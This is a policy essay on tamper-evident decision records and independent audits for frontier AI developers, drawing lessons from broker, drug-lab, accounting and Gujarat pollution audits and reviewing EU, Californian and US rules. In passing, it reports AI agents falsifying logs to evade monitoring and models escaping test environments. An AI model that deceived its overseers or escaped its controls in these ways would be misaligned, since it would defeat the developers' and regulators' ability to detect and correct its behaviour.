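Nobody appears to have completed an audit at AAL-2 yet. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest and could reach that level if it lasts for months and includes decision records. OpenAI's pilots address narrower questions, mostly about how models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. A longer follow-up, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

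Earlier work was even narrower. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach excluded decisions by OpenAI's staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, but the report was about the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the fee never depend on the result, but describes this as insufficient because the auditor may still believe that its next contract, or continued access, depends on a favorable report. Other professions consider an auditor's independence threatened if one client supplies more than about 10 or 15% of its fees. That limit is hard to apply with so few frontier developers. Insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy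 could pay instead. The paper doesn't recommend one of these over the others because there is little evidence on how well they work.

The evaluators now inside the companies have different ties to them. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would find that condition hard to meet. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work.

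Refusing payment doesn't end METR's dependence on access, which it admitted considering during the Hugging Face investigation. Still, METR has published unwelcome findings. Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Two months later, in a review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on AI research and development did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey it relied on was weak. This is encouraging, though an auditor that was paid fees might have been more cautious.

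### Regulators, shareholders and courts

Regulators need unredacted records because they can compare companies and, where the law allows, compel a change. But a developer's file in a government archive could become public through parliament, as the Medicare emails did. Officials can avoid this by reading the most sensitive entries at the company and taking away only their notes and the relevant hashes. For documents they must keep, the internal audit paper points to the US Federal Reserve, which restricts access to confidential information about banks according to a person's role and purpose.

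Shareholders have a narrower right under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. They can inspect a company's books and records for a purpose connected with their interest as shareholders, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing by directors. A general concern for public safety isn't enough. The law used to leave "books and records" undefined, and judges could extend the term to emails when the formal papers were inadequate. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let an investor in the software company Palantir inspect emails because the company had conducted relevant business informally.

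Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. The law now lists the records that shareholders can inspect, including board and committee minutes and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. To get other records, a shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary and essential. If a company keeps no minutes, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent.

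At a frontier developer, a risk acceptance signed by the head of security therefore probably falls outside the list unless it went to the board. A safety briefing after which the directors took no action may also fall outside it. The amendments thus give managers a reason to keep awkward records away from the board, while the *Caremark* ruling gives directors a reason to have such records brought to them.

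Courts can obtain much more once a lawsuit begins, including emails and testimony, and judges can seal sensitive exhibits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case reaches the exchange of documents, the state could ask who approved the test conditions and who allowed testing to resume on 7 July.

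### The public

Most people will never read an entry, but they can use a published summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing each audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. A developer could add the role of the person who approved each release, the number of waivers and accepted risks still open, and the log's latest hash and entry count. If a court opened the log years later, anyone could use the hash to check that the entries recorded before the summary had not changed.

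### Theft, leaks and surveillance

A good audit trail would be valuable to a thief, who could even be one of the company's own models. It shows where the company keeps each checkpoint, which safeguards have failed and which risks the company has accepted.

Storing hashes instead of weights, transcripts and test questions removes the most dangerous content from the log, and on-site reading limits the number of copies. But neither helps with the entries that people have to read. An entry such as "We know that the monitor misses this kind of attack" is useful to a reviewer and an attacker for the same reason.

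Staged redaction can help when an entry describes a gap in the company's monitoring. Auditors and regulators would read the full entry, while the public would learn only that the company had accepted a gap until a certain date. The company would publish the description once it had fixed the gap. If the logging software hashes each field separately, with a random string added, readers of the redacted version can check the visible fields against the anchored log and later confirm that the newly published text is what the company originally wrote.

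Leaks to competitors are a realistic concern because the same few organisations evaluate several developers. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding model architecture, and METR's embedded staff don't share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Companies negotiating a merger similarly use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. The argument for secrecy is strongest for training methods and much weaker for decision records, since a rival gains little from learning who signed a waiver or when it expires. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, an independent arbitrator should settle it.

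The hardest objection to answer is that audit trails could be used to surveil staff. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, people with these fears will write cautious entries and avoid auditors.

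Logging every access is the usual safeguard against misuse, and it deters managers from browsing the audit trail for critics. But if the company controls the access log, it can see which entries an auditor has opened and prepare its answers. It could even work out which employee tipped the auditor off. It would be better for the auditor to keep the record of its own searches and interviews and send the company only a hash of that record each day. If the company suspected a leak, it could demand to see the record, and an arbitrator would decide how much to disclose. Private interviews, which METR has asked developers to allow, need the same protection. Under OpenAI's current terms for Apollo, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with the evaluators unless the company is involved first.

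## What compulsory records and outside audits achieved in other industries

A common complaint about compulsory records is that companies fill in the forms and carry on as before. If that is right, a frontier developer could keep a complete, tamper-evident trail, host auditors and still make the same decisions. Stockbroking, drug manufacturing, corporate accounting and pollution control have had record-keeping or audit duties for years, so they offer some evidence on whether the complaint holds.

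### Brokers' unalterable copies

US securities brokers must keep records of their business, many of them for three years. From 1997, brokers who stored these records electronically had to use a format that prevented anyone from rewriting or erasing them, known as "write once, read many", or WORM. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had optical disks in mind, but later accepted software that blocks changes.

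Many brokers kept two sets of records. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the systems brokers used for business changed with every trade and were easy to search, while the write-once, read-many (WORM) copies were static snapshots that firms often kept only to comply with SEC rules. Even the SEC's staff usually worked with data from the live systems and asked for the WORM copy only if they suspected that someone had altered a record.

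Since 2023 brokers have been able to choose an audit trail instead. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) requires the trail to record every change and deletion, the time of each action, the identity of any person responsible, and anything else needed to recreate the original. Brokers can keep this trail in their existing business system. Several industry groups had asked for a looser rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted "a specific and testable outcome", in this case the ability to produce a changed or deleted record in its original form.

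A rule for AI developers could use the same test. A regulator would pick a past release approval and ask to see it as signed, along with every later edit. The company would pass if it could produce these records, so nobody would have to argue about whether its record-keeping systems were appropriate.

The SEC's treatment of drafts would suit AI developers less well. After brokers asked when the audit trail has to begin, the SEC limited it to the final records that its rules require. That makes sense for a daily list of trades, which software updates all day. But if someone softened a warning in a safety report before it reached the decision-makers, only the drafts would show the change. A developer's trail should therefore begin no later than the first version an author sends to someone else for review.

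The SEC estimated that an audit-trail system would cost a large firm $1 million to build and $120,000 a year to run, and a small firm about a tenth of that. It didn't measure whether audit trails or write-once (WORM) records made brokers more honest, and much of its information about WORM came from firms that wanted a cheaper rule. An unalterable copy that examiners rarely open may still deter tampering, but the SEC's account doesn't show how much.

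### Audit trails that nobody reviewed in drug laboratories

The audit-trail option depends on the trail staying switched on, which has not always happened at drug manufacturers. A 1997 regulation from the FDA, the US drug regulator, calls for secure, time-stamped audit trails for required records kept electronically. In a typical laboratory, an instrument measures the purity of a drug sample, and its software logs each run and any later change to the result.

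In warning letters during the 2010s, the FDA described laboratories where staff switched off the audit trail, shared a password or had administrator rights that let them delete their own results. Some analysts ran unofficial "trial" tests first and recorded only the runs that passed. In other laboratories the audit trail worked, but nobody reviewed it. The FDA uses the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until the sample passes and discarding the failures. An AI developer that logged only its lowest score on a test of dangerous capabilities would be doing much the same.

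Able Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs in New Jersey, recalled its whole product line in 2005 after investigators found that staff had replaced failing test results with passing ones. The laboratory's electronic records still contained enough evidence of the failures to expose the misconduct, but they hadn't prevented it, because the people approving the drugs relied on the reported results.

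In 2018 guidance, the FDA recommended that staff review the audit trail for critical data before they approve a record. It also recommended that system administrators be independent of the people responsible for the records' content. If a frontier AI developer followed the same practices, the person who signs a release approval would first see a list of every run of the relevant tests, including the aborted ones. The evaluation team couldn't change the logging settings, and switching off the log would create an entry in a separate system.

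These findings can't show how common the problem was, because the FDA chooses which plants to inspect partly by risk and its warning letters describe the plants that did badly. There also appears to be no controlled comparison of laboratories that did and didn't review their audit trails.

### Audits of financial controls

Accounting offers better comparisons, because some companies must have an outside audit of their financial controls and others don't. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and other scandals. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to report on those controls. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could at first postpone this audit, and in 2010 Congress exempted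 them permanently.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. However, some of them wrongly reported that their controls worked and so didn't fix them, which reduced their operating performance by an estimated $719 million. Their share prices also fell later than they would have if the companies had disclosed the problems, which delayed a $935 million drop in market value. The $719 million and $935 million shouldn't be added together, because the delay mostly moved losses from investors who sold before the drop to those who bought from them.

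According to a summary by freewritings.law (2018), the study covered 5,302 exempt firms and estimated that about 9.3% of those reporting effective controls actually had ineffective ones. The share had to be estimated because no auditor had checked. It suggests that a fairly small minority caused the losses, while every exempt firm saved on fees. A typical exempt firm may therefore have been better off without the audit, even though exempt firms as a group were not.

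Other studies are less favourable to the requirement:

- Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million threshold as a natural experiment. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but compliance was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small firms.
- McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, studied a later exemption for companies with low revenue. They found no sign that these companies' controls or accounts got worse compared with companies just over the limit.
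- A study by Nagy, which Accounting Today reported, found that 20% of the financial reports from companies that did not comply with section 404 had to be reissued because of serious errors, against 14.5% from those that did. Much of that gap had other causes, such as the companies' recent growth.

The findings of Ge and McCallen may conflict less than they seem to. A company that stops paying for an audit may keep the controls it built while it was being audited, at least for a few years. A company without an outside auditor may also report no new weaknesses because nobody is looking for them. But McCallen and colleagues also checked the accounts for misstatements, a more direct test, and found no increase there either. It seems that audits of controls do some good, mainly at the minority of companies that misjudge or misreport their own controls, and that the benefit doesn't always exceed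 the cost.

Few of the newly exempt companies in the McCallen study bought the audit voluntarily, which the researchers took as a sign that companies didn't think it worth the price. A frontier developer might make the same calculation, but that calculation would leave out most of the people a bad release could harm. The cost argument is also weaker for frontier developers because they are very large spenders. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Sarbanes-Oxley costs weigh proportionally more on smaller companies.

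*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that some companies near the threshold tried to avoid having to comply by temporarily lowering their market value in the quarters when it counted, partly by reporting lower earnings. Any AI rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing or revenue would give companies the same incentive to stay below the limit.

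### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons.

The audit rules were strict, but the regulator believed the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. Auditors needed a technical qualification and a new certificate every two years, and they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. Yet plants could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished,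 arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
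2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants that had kept the old system, and found that about 29% of the original readings falsely reported compliance. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

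| Plants | In auditors' reports | In back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the particle limit, but 59% were above it in the back-checks. Auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without being low enough to attract attention.

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new one, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted better auditors. But it didn't end false reporting, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. It also didn't persuade more plants to take part, and roughly three in ten submitted no audit each year under either arrangement.

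Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power when its inspectors found a reading just over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was over ten times the limit.

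Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the scheme's benefit at $7,300 per plant, against a cost of $1,300. They warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions and that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors if the scheme ran longer.

### When records change conduct

The box-ticking objection is accurate for the old Gujarat system and the drug laboratories, and partly for the brokers' WORM copies. Stricter rules alone don't answer it, because Gujarat already had certificates, rotation of auditors and severe penalties. False paperwork can also discourage inspections. An official who read that 93% of plants met the particle limit had less reason to inspect them than one who had no figures.

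Under the Gujarat reform, someone outside the plant regularly compared the report with a second measurement, and the auditor no longer depended on the plant for pay. The form of the report stayed the same. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but two results offer hints. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, and auditors at plants under the old arrangement became more accurate after one of their other clients had been back-checked. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing figures.

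The dirtiest plants had a reason to act because an honest report could lead to closure. Honest reports had little effect on plants slightly over the limit, which faced only mild penalties. Similarly, a record of an AI developer's decisions would change little if the worst result of a bad entry were a critical paragraph in an auditor's report.

For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent of a back-check is to rerun a random sample of its logged evaluations. Someone other than the company and its regular auditor would load the saved checkpoint, repeat the test and compare the scores. Approvals can't be rerun, but an outsider could pick a few at random and interview the people who signed them to learn whether they had read the evidence listed in each entry. Central payment would also be easy to copy, for instance through the regulator-run fund already suggested for AI audits.

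The replies to the objection are weaker for records that nobody checks at the time. Such records can still help after an accident, as they did at Able Laboratories, but there is little reason to expect them to change what a company does in the meantime.

### Where the comparison is weak

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the accounting studies cover thousands of companies. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so randomly assigning half of them to a new audit scheme would show little about its effect. Randomising within companies might be more informative. If a developer ran 200 safety evaluations a year, an outside body could repeat 40 of them, chosen at random and not announced in advance, and track how far the developer's reported scores differ from its own.

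Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy, because the few qualified organisations would have to move between rival companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. The case for longer assignments would be even stronger at a company whose methods are new and mostly secret.

The pollution auditors also had a fixed legal limit and a standard procedure for measuring against it. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, and the same model's scores vary with the prompt and by chance. Evaluators would have to learn how much honest results vary before anyone could base pay or penalties on differences in scores.

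A yearly audit of financial controls is useful because the controls usually last longer than a year, whereas an AI developer may replace a model or its safeguards within weeks. In one respect AI is easier to check than pollution, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But the developer would also have to save the filters, instructions and tools that surrounded the model, or the back-check would be testing a different product.

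Finally, researchers in Gujarat could measure pollution directly by sampling water and air. The accidents that people fear most from frontier AI are rare, and some have never happened, so several years without one would be weak evidence that the records had made developers more careful. Researchers studying AI developers would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether companies close their waivers on time, delay releases after bad results or report incidents sooner.

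## How far present laws and company pledges require such a record

Governments have begun to require safety documents from frontier developers. Developers can write these documents when they are due, but an audit trail has to exist before anyone asks for it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* has the most detailed requirements, but it is voluntary, and signing it isn't conclusive proof that a developer complies with the EU's AI Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is binding on anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 29 September 2026, Donald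 Trump and executives from six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a pledge whose main terms appear in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

The table compares what these four texts require. For the FRONTIER Act, it covers the rules on reports and audits.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Law | Bill in committee | Pledge |
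| Training runs | Description of training method and data | No record | No record | Monitoring during training, but no record |
| Evaluations | All relevant results, with methods and sample transcripts | Published summary | Published results | No record |
| Release decisions | Reasons for going ahead and how the company decided | Published policy on reviewing tests before release | Same, plus a yearly audit of whether the company followed it | No record |
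| Accepted risks | Why the risk is acceptable, and what would change that | Regular summary of risks from internal use | Same, plus reasons for departing from the company's framework | No record |
| Board deliberations | Reports to the board or a similar body; no minutes | No record | No record | Reports to a board committee; no minutes |
| Kept for | 10 years, 5 years or no stated period | 5 years, for redacted text | Audit report: until 5 years after the model's withdrawal | No period |
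| Who can see it | AI Office | State officials, who receive summaries | Auditors; officials see the audit report | The company's auditor and board committee |
| Are later changes detectable? | In reports the AI Office already holds | In published documents | In published documents | No |
| Are omissions detectable? | Partly, through samples | Partly, through whistleblowers | Partly, through auditors' access | Only if the auditor looks |

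### Five years or ten in the EU Code

The Code sets retention periods of five and ten years for different records, so summaries of it give both figures. Under Measure 10.1, a developer keeps detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its use in products, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Under Measure 9.4, it keeps information about a serious incident for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), adds a ten-year period for old versions of the model's general documentation. If a model is released in September 2026, its developer must keep the description of its tests until at least September 2036, but could delete in September 2031 its file on an incident that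 happened and was documented in the month of release.

Records of decisions get weaker protection. Developers must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, but Measure 10.1 sets no retention period for this information and lets them leave it scattered until the AI Office asks them to compile it.

An account written on request is a poor substitute for a record made at the time, because its author already knows which decision the regulator doubts and how that decision turned out. The same problem arises with serious incidents. According to one of the Code's recitals, developers need to document relevant information beforehand because it is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident. This reasoning also applies to a release approval recorded only in an email thread.

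The Code has stronger requirements for what a developer must explain at release. By then, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim version if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and a description of how the developer decided to proceed. The Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of a change that a report should cover. If OpenAI followed these rules for GPT-6 Astra, the AI Office has some information missing from the public documents, including something close to a list of events that would reopen the decision. But a developer can comply without describing the options it rejected, any dissent, or the documents the decision-makers had read.

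The Model Report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, so a developer would find it hard to justify leaving out the 52% score in the earlier example. For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a model misbehaved in 5% of a test's transcripts, five samples would include at least one of those transcripts only about 23% of the time. The company must separately supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

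The AI Office keeps a copy of each Model Report, so a developer can't secretly rewrite one, but the internal records behind the report lack this protection. The transparency chapter requires companies to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", such as errors from a faulty backup, but this doesn't cover deliberate edits.

After a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer has five days to report, counted from when it became aware of its model's involvement. The report must include the dates of the incident, the harm and the chain of events that led to it, but it doesn't have to include the date the developer became aware, so the AI Office can't tell from the required contents alone whether the report was on time. For the Medicare breach, the date of OpenAI's internal note showed that the company had waited four weeks.

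### What the Commission has asked for since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request a developer's documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. In extreme cases it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a Commission spokesman said in September, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

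The Commission sent its first requests within a month of gaining these powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more plausible because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August. Some requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

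On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission therefore asked how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its earlier requests.

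The Commission can fine a company for leaving an incident out, but only if it finds out about the incident. Even an honest company could give the wrong number of incidents, since developers, according to Virkkunen, sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. An audit trail would show when staff learned of each known incident, and the AI Office could compare those dates with the reports it received. It wouldn't reveal incidents that nobody had noticed.

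The AI Office also needs enough people to read the material. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### California and the states that followed

SB 53 relies mainly on publication. A large developer must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it reviews test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This last duty is valuable because it can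 cover models that are never released.

The only retention period in these duties is five years, for text that a company redacts from a published document. If a developer published only the average of 42.4% from the earlier example, it might breach the act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would need the five separate scores to prove the breach, but the publication duties don't require the developer to keep them.

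An earlier California bill, SB 1047 (the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), would have required somewhat more. Developers would have had to keep the full text of their safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to show it to the Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

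SB 53 can indirectly require an audit trail, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a company promised in its framework to log every release approval and waiver, failing to do so would break the law. The promise would also strengthen the position of staff who report missing entries, since the act protects certain employees who report violations. The company could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

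The act defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach doesn't appear to fit any of these. It might fit the remaining category, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, because some agents falsified their logs. But the deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could dispute that.

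*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the act as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs more capacity for outside evaluation and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also warns that officials aren't yet prepared for AI that fully automates AI research. Its contributors know the subject well, but some have since moved to organisations with a stake in it: one writer to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the Office of Emergency Services.

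Better records would help with both the evaluation and incident gaps, because both concern evidence. More evaluators would achieve little if companies hadn't kept the material evaluators need to check. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to require in company frameworks. The state could require them to state who approves a release, what evidence the approvers must see and where the company records the decision.

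According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois measure is SB 315. California legislators have also considered SB 813, which concerns private organisations that would verify safety measures, and AB 1405, which concerns the enrolment of AI auditors.

### Federal bills and the White House commitment

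The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The developer would have to give the auditor access to records, staff and systems, and couldn't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor's report would describe any material departures from the framework and the reasons for them, so it would resemble a list of waivers.

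The largest developers, those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework itself was adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and send its findings to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate changes to the final report before officials saw it.

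However, auditors can examine only the records that exist. The bill's audit rules specify how long a developer must keep the auditor's report, but not which records of its own decisions it must create. If a company's executives made all their decisions by phone, it could give an auditor full access and still have very few records to show. A good auditor would criticise this, since the report must assess the company's internal controls, but could not reconstruct the decisions.

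Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make federal reviews of advanced AI systems mandatory and put the Energy Department in charge of them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Both bills face obstacles because Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). In September, a coalition urged the White House to publish the framework for its existing voluntary reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

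The Joint Commitment is much shorter than the bills. It is two pages long, one of them filled with signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to require these steps by law. The pledge establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

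The four promises don't mention records, though an auditor could hardly tell whether a control had worked without them. They also don't specify how much the auditor may see. Under the pledge, the board committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors. It might still never hear of a concern that an engineer emails to a manager who doesn't pass it on. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach and that the company had ignored them.

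### Safety cases as a condition for training

In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose in a particular setting. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

Signatories of the EU Code already commit to continuing a model's development only if they have judged its risks acceptable, but the Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market. If a company judged the risks acceptable in March and released the model in September, the AI Office might not see the reasons for six months. If the company shelved the model, the AI Office might never see them. A compulsory safety case would require a dated document to exist before the next stage of training began.

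A safety case for continuing a run might claim that the model can't leave its test environment, that monitors would notice sabotage, and that the weights are secure against theft. Each claim would need evidence, such as a test of a specific checkpoint, and would depend on assumptions. If an assumption failed, as OpenAI's assumption about internet access did before the Hugging Face breach, someone would have to repair the argument and approve a new version before work resumed.

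An audit trail could link each claim in a safety case to the log entry for its evidence and keep every version the company submitted. Without those links, the safety case could omit unfavourable tests and become a longer, more persuasive system card. The EU Code's requirement to report all relevant evaluation results would be a useful addition.

The rule would also need to specify when a company needs a new case and who has to accept it. Training often continues in stages after the main run, and a company could call almost any stage a minor update. METR's template already ties quick evaluations to each doubling of effective compute, and a safety case could follow the same schedule. If only the company's own managers had to accept the case, it would amount to a decision record with better reasoning. A regulator that could reject the case would add an outside check, but would need far more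 technical staff.

### Reports and the records behind them

The difference between a report and a continuous record is clearest some years after a decision. Suppose that in 2029 the AI Office wants to know whether the people who approved a 2026 release had seen a worrying test result. The Office would have its own copy of the Model Report, and the developer would still have to keep its description of the tests. But the developer might compile its account of who saw the result, and when, only in 2029, from whatever emails had survived. Officials could fine the company if they proved the account false, but they would have little to compare it with.

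The AI Office could reduce this problem with little effort by asking for the current hash and entry count of the developer's decision log with each Model Report. Developers generally have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, and each update would give the office a new hash and count for checking later answers.

No developer currently has to keep such a log, so requiring one would mean changing the Code. The obvious place is Measure 10.1, which could require companies to record key decisions when they make them, rather than compile a record on request, and to keep those records for at least as long as the descriptions of their evaluations. For models used only inside the company, the period should run from their last use. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.
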